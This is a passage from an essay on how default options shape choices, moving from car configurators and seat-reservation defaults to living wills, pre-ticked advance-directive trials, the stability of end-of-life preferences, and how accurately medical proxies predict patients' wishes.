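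That may be right, but a theory of exhaustion is harder to test if exhausted people report an easier time. In all the experiments, long lists at the start led people to accept more defaults, but the results differed on how people felt afterwards, perhaps because the car buyers had to live with the result.

The order effect may have other causes. In *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012), Jonathan Levav, Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin found that people looked through more of the options when the number of options rose from one decision to the next. Perhaps people who begin by comparing all four gearshifts carry on in the same way. That explanation doesn't rely on mental fuel, but it doesn't explain why the car buyers who began with the colours chose carefully at first and then stopped. Iyengar and Agrawal think that starting small also helps people work out what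 they like. Hoeffler and Ariely's noise experiments gave weak evidence for starting with hard choices instead.

### What configurators do well

The evidence doesn't support concluding from these results that people should not specify products at all. *Consumer Preferences for Mass Customization* (Dellaert and Stremersch, 2004) weighs the benefit that more options let a buyer get closer to her ideal product against the risk that having more comparisons to make leads her to take shortcuts and miss it. Its experiment with computer purchases varied how many components people could customize and how many versions of each they could choose from. Within the range tested, more options made the product more useful to buyers without making the task seem significantly more complex.

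There is also less evidence than one might expect that long lists generally put people off. In Iyengar's well-known study in a Californian grocery shop, 30% of the people who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009) looked for the conditions that produce this effect. They found only one, having to justify the choice, and so questioned how widespread the effect is.

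People who know the product well benefit most from configurators. Dellaert and Stremersch found that experts saw the task as less complex than novices did, and that complexity interfered less with their finding a suitable computer. This fits the laboratory evidence that preferences are steadier when the options are familiar. Kurniawan, So and Tseng (2006), in *Consumer decision quality in mass customisation*, found that people were more satisfied with both the process and the product when they configured it than when they selected a finished one. According to Fuchs (2022), buyers will pay extra for products they have customized, but their choices can put off later buyers. Data that include more than 500,000 used-car listings support this, particularly for choices about appearance. If tastes differ that much, a single standard car would suit many people badly.

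Dellaert and Stremersch recommend defaults in configurators because they reduce complexity. They advise sellers to make a basic version the default, since an advanced one may lead people to buy more than they need. Herrmann and colleagues advise setting the default between the medium and the highest price. The advice differs because Dellaert and Stremersch want to bring the buyer close to her ideal product, whereas Herrmann and colleagues want to maximize sales. Anyone filling in a permissions template should similarly ask whether its designer chose the defaults to protect her, save her time or get her to share more.

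### What an untouched default shows

Goldstein and colleagues describe a European railway that changed its website so that tickets included a seat reservation, for one or two euros, unless the customer unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%.

Suppose the same kinds of people bought tickets before and after, and the ticked box didn't put anyone off reserving. Then 9% of tickets went to people who wanted a reservation enough to ask for one, and 53% to people who disliked it enough to remove it. The other 38% went to people who accepted the form's default. Under the new form, only 9 of every 47 reservations, about one in five, belonged to someone who would have asked for one. The rest may have belonged to people who were indifferent, hadn't noticed the box, or had a mild preference that wasn't worth a click.

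A changed default is much better evidence of a person's preference than an unchanged one, since the person noticed the setting and cared enough to change it. It shows the direction of the preference better than its strength, however, because people who change a default often choose a value near it. If a manager lowers a template's spending limit from €1,000 to €800, her assistant can be fairly sure that she wants a limit below €1,000, but she might have written €400 on a blank form.

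Across three experiments and a field study with a carmaker, Donkers and colleagues also found that a choice had less effect on later choices when it was an accepted default. They argue that a buyer who actively picks an expensive option may conclude that she values quality and then choose more expensive options, whereas a buyer who accepts the same option as a default learns little about herself. An assistant who predicts the manager's other wishes from her settings should likewise give less weight to those she left at the default.

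Removing the defaults would force everyone to answer, and some carmakers do this for engines and exterior colours. But people with no view must then invent one, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that they may choose without understanding the options. In three studies, Desiraju instead kept the default and added information about how preferences differ. This helped people match their choices to their preferences better than an ordinary default or a forced choice did. On the manager's form, the line about non-refundable fares might say that "allow" suits people whose plans rarely change. If her meetings often move, she then has a reason to change the setting.

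## Living wills

Unlike the manager's assistant, who can call her about an oversold flight, a doctor cannot ask a patient in a coma what she wants. In a living will, a person writes down, while she can still decide, which treatments she would accept or refuse if she became too ill to speak for herself. A living will is one type of advance directive. The other common type, a durable power of attorney for health care, appoints a proxy to decide for her, and many forms combine the two.

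*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* describes a 2013 trial by Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues that used a form adapted from one a Pennsylvania medical society publishes. The patient first chooses whether her overall goal is to extend her life or to minimize pain and suffering. She then accepts or refuses each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which someone presses on her chest to restore her circulation. She can skip questions or add comments, and two witnesses or a notary must sign the form.

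Each answer in a living will permits or forbids a treatment in any future illness that leaves the patient unable to make decisions. A woman who refuses a ventilator may be picturing the last week of terminal cancer, but her answer also applies to a pneumonia from which she would probably recover.

American law has encouraged living wills since 1990, when the Patient Self-Determination Act required hospitals to tell patients about them. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that the policy has failed and that Congress should repeal the act. For living wills to work, they say, people must have them, decide what they would want, and state it accurately. The document must then reach the people making the decisions, and they must understand and heed it. Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that none of these five conditions is met or is likely to be.

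### Having a living will and knowing what to put in it

Fagerlin and Schneider cite an estimate that about 18% of Americans had a living will. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Some people put off writing one or think living wills are for the old. Others doubt that a living will would change their treatment, or would rather leave the decision to their family. Fagerlin and Schneider therefore think that many people without a living will have deliberately chosen not to have one, and that more publicity would not change their minds.

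This part of their case is the most out of date, at least for people who are already ill. When Halpern and colleagues recruited patients with serious lung disease between 2010 and 2012, they excluded 391 of the 704 they questioned (56%) for already having an advance directive. Some of the 391 may have only appointed a proxy, not written a living will, but 56% is still far above 18%.

Deciding what to write is harder. Fagerlin and Schneider report that only 46% of people in Oregon, which had recently held two referendums on assisted suicide, knew that patients may legally stop life-sustaining treatment. People also greatly overestimate how often CPR works. Even when people are given the facts, their answers depend on the wording. In one study, researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different ways. The participants accepted it 12% of the time when the description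 was negative, 18% when it used the language of an existing directive, and 30% when it was positive. Over three-quarters changed their answer at least once, although the medical case stayed the same.

More careful thought may not help much. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a randomized trial in which seriously ill hospital patients made choices about life support in four medical scenarios. Some had to answer intuitively and others were encouraged to deliberate, but the two groups made similar choices. Perhaps the patients' intuitions already reflected their values, or thinking harder about an illness one has never had adds little information.

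A small study of childbirth shows why imagining a situation may not be enough. Before labour, eighteen women said how they felt about avoiding pain and avoiding anaesthesia. Their preferences were fairly stable until active labour began, when they shifted towards avoiding pain. After the birth, they again leaned towards avoiding anaesthesia when considering their next child's birth. Even having just been through labour did not make their calm preferences match the ones they had held during it.

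Illness can also make people accept conditions they once thought unbearable. The writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio and later cancer, wrote that "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for." A patient who can no longer speak can't tell her doctor that she has changed her mind, so the doctor has only the document she wrote when she was well.

### Forms that were too general, then too specific

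Fagerlin and Schneider describe three generations of living wills. The earliest stated wishes in general terms. Their university's hospital offered a form that began "My desires concerning medical treatment are" and left fourteen blank lines. A patient might write that she wants no heroic measures, but a doctor would still have to decide whether a week on a ventilator is heroic.

Designers responded with detailed questionnaires, which are easier to apply but much harder to fill in. A form that covers five treatments in each of four medical conditions requires twenty answers, and the patient may not understand the treatments or the conditions. Each answer fills in one cell of the permission table described earlier.

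The third generation of living wills, the "values history", asks patients about their general beliefs so that others can infer their choices about specific treatments. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that many people would finish such a document or that it would settle much. They quote the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." A patient who writes that she values her independence might refuse dialysis because it would make her depend on a machine, or accept it because it would let her keep living at home.

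Wills that distribute property mostly work, despite a similar drafting problem. Fagerlin and Schneider attribute this to how narrow the task is. Most people have little to leave and few plausible heirs, and lawyers have developed standard phrases with predictable meanings over centuries. Courts apply a default rule when someone fails to express a wish properly. A living will, by contrast, must cover many illnesses, and the relatives and doctors who interpret it lack legal training. When Schneider asked people what was in their living wills, the most common answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

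The trade-off between general and specific forms is most severe when a healthy person tries to plan for every possible illness. Someone who already has a disease with a fairly predictable course needs far fewer instructions. Fagerlin and Schneider would consider recommending a living will to a patient whose condition is clear, whose crisis is close, and whose preferences are specific and strong.

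### Getting the document to the bedside

Lawyers draw up roughly half of all living wills, often years before anyone needs them. In one study, 62% of patients had not given their living will to their doctor. Another study checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission. Only 26% of the charts recorded the directive accurately, and 16% contained the form itself. Fagerlin and Schneider consider getting living wills to doctors the easiest of the five problems to fix, though they think the cost would be too high.

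Even when a living will reaches the hospital, it may not change much. In one study, patients with and without directives had similar numbers of tests and operations, similar hospital stays and similar costs. In another, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with their living will. Relatives predict patients' wishes no better with the document than without it, but it did help emergency doctors who had never met the patients, so a living will may be most useful to people who don't know the patient.

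A team led by Joan Teno looked into why directives had so little effect and found no evidence that doctors were simply overruling patients. The directives were often too vague for the situation at hand, and relatives were sometimes absent or overwhelmed. Nobody treated a directive as relevant until the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill", by which point further treatment looked pointless anyway. With some diseases, patients barely reach that point before they die. The typical prognosis for a patient with heart failure, even on the day before death, is still a 50% chance of living another six months.

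Doctors also use their own judgement about which instructions to follow. In one survey, they considered a directive that listed specific treatments, from a patient who had also appointed a proxy and discussed her wishes with them. All of the doctors would have withheld CPR, 82% artificial nutrition, 70% simple tests, and only 13% pain medication. Someone else has to apply a living will, and nothing enforces it automatically the way the payment card blocks a €405 ticket.

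### How often people change their minds

Fagerlin and Schneider cite an unpublished meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 71% of preferences for life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, with individual studies ranging from 57% to 89%. They stress that almost a third of preferences changed within periods as short as two years.

A more favourable review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014), found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable data. Those 17 studies happen to be 71% of the 24, but the earlier 71% is a share of preferences, not of studies. The two reviews do not disagree much about the facts.

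It is hard to tell whether 71% is high, since even random answers to a question with two options would match 50% of the time. If everyone had a fixed leaning and gave their usual answer slightly more than 82% of the time, two answers from the same person would match 71% of the time. The rate would also be 71% if 42% of people never wavered and the other 58% answered at random. A living will would record a real leaning for everybody in the first case, but in the second it would be reliable for fewer than half of the people who sign one, and nobody could tell from a single form which people those are.

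A more recent review reports much more change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) combined 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients in total. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference.

Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once during a study, and when a study gave several figures they used the highest. The number of interviews ranged from two to seven. With this measure, more interviews will produce more instability even if nobody's views ever change. Suppose each patient gives her settled answer at the first interview, and then has a 10% chance of giving a different one at each later interview, perhaps because she is tired or misunderstands the question. The share of patients who have changed at least once after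 n further interviews is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The share of patients who have given a different answer at least once is 10% after one further interview, 27% after three and 47% after six, even though 90% of patients give their original answer at each one.

From two interviews to seven, the share in this example rises by an average of 7.4 percentage points per interview. In the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each additional interview was associated with a rise of 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). Random wavering alone could therefore produce the pattern, but the pattern also fits Murali and colleagues' interpretation that preferences are highly dynamic and infrequent interviews miss many of the changes.

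The length of follow-up should help separate them, since only lasting changes of mind accumulate. Murali and colleagues found no association between the length of a study and the share of patients who changed their minds. Preferences seemed less stable when interviews were further apart, but that result could easily be chance, and 15 studies are too few to settle the question.

Random error can't be the whole explanation, however, because several of the studies linked changes to patients' health, mood, or understanding of their prognosis. In one, patients who had recently been in hospital tended to shift towards wanting to die at home. In another, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. An older study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe found that people wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after a hospital stay, but had almost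 returned to their original preferences three to six months later.

Temporary shifts like that complicate living wills, because the written answer needs to match what the patient would want on the day her doctors use it. Whether she wavered in between doesn't matter. If illness changes what people want, the match could be at its worst on that day. But Auriemma and colleagues found nine studies of changes in health, which together showed no consistent effect on preferences.

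### People who have already written one

The best evidence that end-of-life preferences are stable comes from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed over 5,700 people with advance directives for six years. Most belonged to a right-to-die association, and the rest to a Christian patients' association whose directive rejects any act intended to end life. Every 18 months, the researchers asked participants whether they had experienced an event such as an illness or a bereavement and, if so, whether their views about the end of life had changed. In both groups, about 97–98% said their views were the same or had become stronger.

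This almost certainly overstates how stable their preferences were, because the researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of asking about the same treatments each time and comparing the answers. Fagerlin and Schneider cite research showing that people have trouble noticing when their views on these treatments have changed. Van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also note that between 6% and 10% of the members of the right-to-die association who had been through such an event had altered their directive or written a new one in the previous 18 months. This may be partly because the association had issued new versions of its forms.

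Only 7% of Dutch people have an advance directive, and most of those in the study had joined an organization with a firm position on how life should end. They are the people we would most expect to have settled views. The result is therefore weak evidence about the general public, but good evidence that some people, with opposite convictions, know what they want and keep wanting it. Studies of a broader range of people also found stable preferences. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, a Spanish study, found that 86% of older patients did not change their preferences, although they were more likely to do so if a relative died or their own illnesses worsened.

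Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences were more stable among people who had planned their care in advance, and that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. If so, a living will is more reliable when it forbids a treatment than when it requests one. The newer studies are less encouraging. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that planning makes preferences more stable, and in one study patients who had initially wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals.

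### Are broad values steadier than treatment choices?

If people waver about feeding tubes but not about what matters to them, a living will could record their values and leave the choice of treatments to others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* gives this idea some support. Researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six aims were to them. At least 80% were consistent about five of them, such as being comfortable, remaining independent and staying out of hospital, but only 61% were consistent about extending life.

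Part of this difference arises because between 82% and 89% of people rated comfort as important each time, which left little room for change. If everyone had answered at random in those proportions, about 65% would still have given comfort the same rating all three times. For extending life, which between 32% and 43% rated as important, the figure would be about 29%. The actual results, 86% for comfort and 61% for extending life, are both well above chance, but the gap between them is smaller than it first appears after allowing for chance.

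Murali and colleagues, however, found that overall goals changed about as often as preferences for specific treatments. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. People who rate aims one at a time can say that comfort, independence and family are all important, and hardly any of them would later change their minds. Some of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed instead asked people to choose between living longer and living more comfortably. A doctor deciding about a ventilator needs to know which the patient would choose. In the study of frail older people, the one aim on which views often changed was the one most likely to conflict with the others.

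There is little evidence. The review *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four studies that looked at general goals of care.

### Forms with a box already ticked

Halpern and colleagues tested how much the form itself affects patients' answers. They randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three real, legally valid directives that differed only in which answers were already marked. One was marked for comfort care and against life-sustaining treatments, another was marked for extending life and for the treatments, and the third was blank. Patients who disagreed with a marked answer could cross it out and initial another.

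Halpern's group repeated the experiment with 515 patients from 20 clinics in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020). In both trials, the ticked box made a large difference to how many patients chose comfort care:

| Form | 2013 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care already ticked | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life extension already ticked | 43% | 37.5% |

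If pre-ticking an answer put nobody off choosing it, then in 2013, 43% of patients would have chosen comfort care on either form, 23% would not have chosen it on either, and 34% would have chosen it only when it was pre-ticked. In 2020, the shares were 37.5%, 36.5% and 26%. So most patients had a strong enough view to resist the default, but about a third in 2013 and a quarter in 2020 did not. The default also affected choices about specific treatments. In 2013, 54% of patients refused a feeding tube when the form pre-ticked comfort care, compared with 26% when it pre-ticked life extension.

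These figures include only patients who returned a completed form, 94 in the first trial's analysis and 264 in the second's. If we count everyone else as not having chosen comfort care, the results fall to 50%, 47% and 31% in 2013, and to 33.9%, 28.5% and 22.0% in 2020. That method is too harsh, because people who don't return a form haven't rejected comfort care. In 2020, between 51% and 55% of each group returned a valid form, so there is little sign that the ticked boxes affected who took part.

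Defaults had a similar effect on Chinese cancer patients in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*. When comfort care was the default, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% on a similar form with no default. Making life extension the default raised the share who chose it from 37.2% to 66%.

### Different documents, same care

The 2020 trial also followed patients for a median of 18 months. The comfort form did not reduce the number of days they lived outside hospital, which was the researchers' main concern. The groups did not differ in quality of life, admissions, place of death or the cost of hospital care. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says his team had expected the comfort default to improve some of these outcomes.

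This is weaker evidence than it looks, though Fagerlin and Schneider would presumably take it as further proof that living wills do not affect care. Across all patients, the share who chose comfort care differed by only 12 percentage points between the two defaults. Some of those patients would also have remained able to make their own decisions throughout the study, so their directives would never have taken effect. Even if doctors had followed every form, the averages for the two groups might hardly have differed.

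Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) propose that people don't trust answers that came from a default. They put 1,706 participants in pairs, with one playing a patient and the other the patient's spouse. Some patients filled in a form that preselected comfort care, and the spouses learned whether the form had a default. Everyone then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. The odds that someone overrode the form were about 1.3 times as high when it had a default. The patients were imaginary, and real relatives usually would not know about a default.

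### Why almost nobody took it back

After patients in the 2013 trial returned their directives, a researcher phoned them, explained how the three forms differed, read out their choices and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 decided to reconsider, and neither ended up changing a decision about care. One returned a new directive that changed only his proxy, and the other never sent one back.

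Most of them had no reason to object, because they would have made the same choice on any of the forms. But if the default had swayed about a third of them, we would expect more than two to object when they found out. Perhaps changing their choice was too much trouble, since a seriously ill person would have had to fill in a new form and find two witnesses or a notary. Some may also not have wanted to tell a researcher on the phone that they had chosen badly.

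In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues used an online version of the form to test whether people keep defaults because changing them takes effort. The participants were university alumni and newspaper readers, and their directives were hypothetical. After completing a form with defaults, some were told that they had been randomly assigned one of two versions with opposite defaults. Everyone then had to fill in the whole form again with nothing ticked, so keeping an answer took as much work as changing it. On the first form, those told afterwards had chosen comfort over specific treatments 46.9% of the time if that was the default and 30.2% of the time if it was not. On the second, the figures were 47.3% and 36.3%. The original default still made a difference of 11 points, down from 17.

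Effort and embarrassment may therefore explain some of the reluctance to revise, but not all of it. These people also cannot have been following advice, since they knew that others had received the opposite default. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have led people to think about the choice in a way that made the ticked answer seem right. On this view, telling a patient about the default cannot restore her original preference, because she did not have one. The form helped shape the preference she now regards as her own.

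In Simon's experiments, the shifts in people's ratings to support their choice of job mostly faded within a week, whereas Loewenstein's participants filled in the second form straight after the first. Giving participants a blank form a month later would better test whether the new preference lasts. Halpern and colleagues asked about satisfaction two months after the phone call and found it equally high in all three groups. But we would expect this whether the patients had adopted the default as their own view or had stopped thinking about it.

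Loewenstein's participants also had firmer views about their overall goal than about specific treatments. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever default they saw, and the default affected only their answers about treatments. In Halpern's trials, the default affected the overall goal as well. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their highly educated participants may have had more definite preferences. People also find it easier to be definite about a hypothetical directive than about one that could soon take effect.

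### What defenders of living wills reply

Halpern and colleagues do not conclude that directives are useless, and they cite observational studies in which people with directives were less likely to die in hospital and more likely to receive the care they wanted. The directives may not have caused these differences, because people who write them probably also talk more to their families and hold stronger views. But the findings conflict with the claim that living wills make no difference.

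Their other argument is that patients without a living will also face a default. Hospitals tend to prolong life unless someone objects, whereas most patients in the 2013 trial preferred comfort when given a blank form. A form with comfort care already ticked might therefore bring treatment closer to what most people want, as long as they can easily choose otherwise. This argument is good for patients on average but weaker for a patient with no settled view, whose answer would come from either the hospital or the form's designer.

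Linda Emanuel, a prominent supporter, defends living wills as a way to help doctors and patients talk about dying. In practice, these conversations can be disappointing. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study that recorded experienced doctors discussing directives with patients who were elderly or seriously ill. The median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor spoke for 3.9 of them. Doctors asked what patients would want if they became "very, very sick", and mostly discussed cases that were either hopeless or easily treatable. Over the six years of the Dutch study, only 42% of the right-to-die members and 28% of the Christian association's members discussed their directives with their family doctor at all.

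There is better evidence that living wills comfort families. In one study, they reduced the distress of relatives who had recently withdrawn life support from a patient. Fagerlin and Schneider object that this comfort is illusory, because living wills make relatives more confident but no more accurate about what the patient would want. That objection matters if the only purpose is to carry out the patient's wishes, but many patients also want to spare their families distress. A daughter who has to make a terrible decision may be grateful for a living will even if it doesn't settle the question.

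### Preparing people to decide at the time

Many supporters have since moved away from relying on forms. The Institute of Medicine's *Dying in America* (2015) judged that well-intentioned earlier efforts to make patients' wishes known and followed had fallen short. Halpern wants planning to take more account of patients' goals and values. Murali and colleagues go further because they found that goals change too. They recommend an ongoing process that prepares patients and families to make decisions when the need arises, instead of recording the decisions beforehand.

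In practice, a woman with heart failure might learn how her disease usually progresses, what a ventilator can and can't do for her, and which choices her family is likely to face. She would not have to decide in advance whether she wants a ventilator. This avoids asking for preferences she may not have yet, and whoever decides later will know the actual diagnosis and prognosis. Murali's review gives a reason to try this approach but does not test whether it improves care. The approach also needs skilled doctors with time to spare, and Halpern and colleagues doubt that every patient would have access to them.

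Preparation helps a patient only while she can still take part in decisions. Living wills apply when she no longer can, and her family or doctors then have to decide even if she has written one. Fagerlin and Schneider therefore recommend that people who want some control over their future care appoint a proxy. The form is short, and most people already know whom they trust. When the decision arises, the proxy will also know things that the patient could not have known when she signed the form.

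## Medical proxies and how much leeway patients give them

A form that appoints a proxy doesn't have to specify any treatments, because the proxy will make each decision when it comes up. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and bioethicist, told the magazine U.S. Catholic that he has no living will because he can't write one that would cover every condition and treatment. He advises people to choose someone to speak for them and then talk to that person.

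In *Who Decides When a Patient Can’t?*, DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues (2017) estimate that nearly 40% of adults in medical wards and hospices cannot make their own decisions, and over 90% in some intensive care units. If such a patient has not named a proxy, most US states rank the relatives whom doctors should turn to (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

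In many countries, a proxy has to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would, even if she prefers another option or thinks it would be better for him. If a daughter thinks dialysis would be good for her father but knows he would refuse it, she should refuse it for him. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question (what would the patient decide now, if he were able to?) and a moral claim (that doctors should do what he would have decided). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual fallback is the patient's best interests, which a proxy considers only when she knows too little about his wishes and values.

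### How often proxies are right

Researchers can't check a proxy's decision with a patient in a coma, so they describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still decide, ask what they would want, and separately ask the proxy to guess the answer. In one scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues quote, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and recovery is unlikely. The question is whether he would want the doctor to try to revive him if his heart stopped.

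An earlier review by the same team, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 19,526 paired answers. Proxies correctly predicted what the patient would want 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors were less accurate than proxies in several studies.

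*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in describing proxies as no more reliable than chance, which would be 50% for a yes-or-no question. But a high percentage can also make proxies seem better at judging patients' wishes than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* covers 200 pairs of patients and proxies, who considered whether the patient should have the drug tPA for a stroke or no treatment. Proxies were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right more often.

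Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, 97.5% of proxies also said yes, so chance agreement was 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, and kappa was only 0.18. Because just five patients refused the drug, this scenario was a weak test of what proxies knew. But kappa was no higher in any of the study's other three scenarios, although proxies were right 76.5% of the time overall.

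### Reading the living will and talking it over

Proxies might predict a patient's wishes better if they had the patient's instructions. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the proxies they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The proxies predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. One group did so without help. The others first read a living will that the patient had just completed, which covered either specific scenarios or general values. Half of these proxies also discussed the living will with the patient.

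None of this made proxies significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. Among pairs where the patient had no earlier directive, those who talked felt that the proxy understood the patient better and were more comfortable with the arrangement. Such a conversation can therefore make a proxy more confident without making them any more likely to choose what the patient wants.

A conversation led by a doctor might be more useful. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, studied 58 pairs of incurably ill patients and their caregivers at a Portuguese palliative care service. The two members of each pair filled in the official Portuguese directive separately. Half of the pairs then spent 40 to 50 minutes discussing the patient's answers with a doctor, while the other half spent as long on the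 patient's symptoms. A month later, the caregivers completed the form again.

Agreement improved on eight of the twelve questions among pairs who discussed the directive and on three among pairs who didn't. Averaged over all twelve, it rose from 70% to 77% with the discussion and fell from 72% to 69% without it. None of the changes was statistically significant, and with only 29 pairs in each group, chance could easily account for them. Agreement about blood transfusions, for example, fell by 18 points among pairs who hadn't discussed the directive. A long talk with a doctor may still help when the illness is real, but a much larger trial would have to confirm it.

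Some patients don't want to give instructions. Hines, Glover and colleagues surveyed 242 dialysis patients and their proxies for *Improving advance care planning by accommodating family preferences* (2001). They found that 62% of proxies wanted written and spoken instructions, but only 39% of patients wanted to provide them.

Some proxies also don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Asking such proxies to guess the patient's answer tests how well they know the patient's preferences without showing what they would decide at the bedside.

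### How much leeway patients want

A proxy who departs from a patient's wishes has failed him only if he wanted her to follow them. Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992), in *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directive followed?*, asked 150 patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and proxy should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests:

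| Leeway to override | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Sixty-one percent of the patients would allow at least some departure from their instructions. But 70% chose one of the two extremes, with 39% allowing no departure and 31% giving complete leeway, so any standard rule about how strictly to read a directive would be badly wrong for a large group of patients.

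Hospital patients in two large American studies, SUPPORT and HELP, had only two choices for what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. They could have their own stated preferences followed or leave the decision to their family and doctor. Fagerlin and Schneider report that 78.0% of the patients in SUPPORT and 70.8% in HELP preferred to leave it to family and doctor. Patients could not choose to give their family just a little leeway, which may partly explain why these majorities are larger than the 42% of dialysis patients who would give a lot of leeway or complete leeway.

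Results vary widely between studies. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to have a proxy decide, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 90%. One of the four studies found only 2%, and excluding it raises the estimate to 71%.

People might grant leeway only because they haven't thought about it. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this with 503 people aged 50 or over in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (2013). They described four medical studies of dementia and asked whether participants would want to be enrolled if they could no longer decide for themselves, then how much leeway participants would give a close relative to do the opposite.

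| Imagined study | Would take part | Some leeway | Complete leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture | 84% | 54.5% | 14.5% |
| New drug | 92% | 55.1% | 15.5% |
| Vaccine | 55% | 52.3% | 9.1% |
| Gene transfer into the brain | 48% | 47.3% | 9.7% |

The researchers assigned some participants to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion. Compared with a control group, these participants became more willing to grant leeway in three of the four cases. The lumbar puncture was the only case where the difference appeared both right after the session and a month later. Learning more did not make participants want to give their relatives less leeway in any of the cases. The study's main weakness is that Kim and colleagues never defined "some leeway", the most common answer. One person may have meant that her daughter could refuse if the study turned out to be dangerous, while another may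 have meant that her daughter could reconsider the whole decision.

People were much more willing to let a relative overrule their consent to a study than their refusal. Among those willing to join a study, 74–81% would let a relative keep them out of it, but among the unwilling, only 36–43% would let a relative enrol them. Those who granted leeway mostly said that the relative would know more by the time of the decision, for instance about a safer vaccine. Those who refused leeway tended to see it as a matter of principle, and one wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine".

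### Deciding who without deciding what

Someone who appoints a proxy and writes nothing else has in effect marked every treatment in the permission table "ask" and named the person to ask. She can do this without knowing whether she would want a ventilator, as long as she trusts her daughter to decide. Fagerlin and Schneider note that many patients care less about which decisions are made than about having people they trust make them. Similarly, the manager may have no opinion on refundable fares but be certain that she wants her assistant, not the airline, to choose the ticket.

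It is also easier to make a good choice of person in advance, because the patient has known her daughter for decades but has never had a stroke. But she may still change her mind about how much control to hand over. In *How would terminally ill patients have others make decisions for them*, Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues (2007) interviewed 147 terminally ill patients about this several times. Most wanted their own wishes, their family's judgment and their doctor's judgment all to count. The average answer about how far to rely on loved ones barely changed in six months, but only 57% of patients wanted the same degree of control after three months as at the start.

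A form can ask patients directly how much leeway they want to give a proxy. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* describes a plan in Maryland to revise the state's directive so that people would say whether they want their instructions taken literally or want a proxy to use judgment. For some patients who give instructions, a doctor or judge could then avoid guessing how binding those instructions were meant to be.

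How much leeway a patient gave also affects how serious it is that proxies guess wrong one time in three. For a patient who gave none, each wrong guess could lead to treatment she had ruled out. If she gave complete leeway, a proxy who overrides her stated wish for a good reason is doing what she asked.

### Predicting choices from other people's answers

If the goal is to match the patient's own choice, a statistical model might do better than a relative. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule that used no information about the individual. They based it on surveys suggesting that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. They applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. Where a scenario gave no odds, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative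 terms.

The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and proxies were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. It is still surprising that proxies, who had often lived with the patient for years, did no better than a one-sentence rule about Americans in general.

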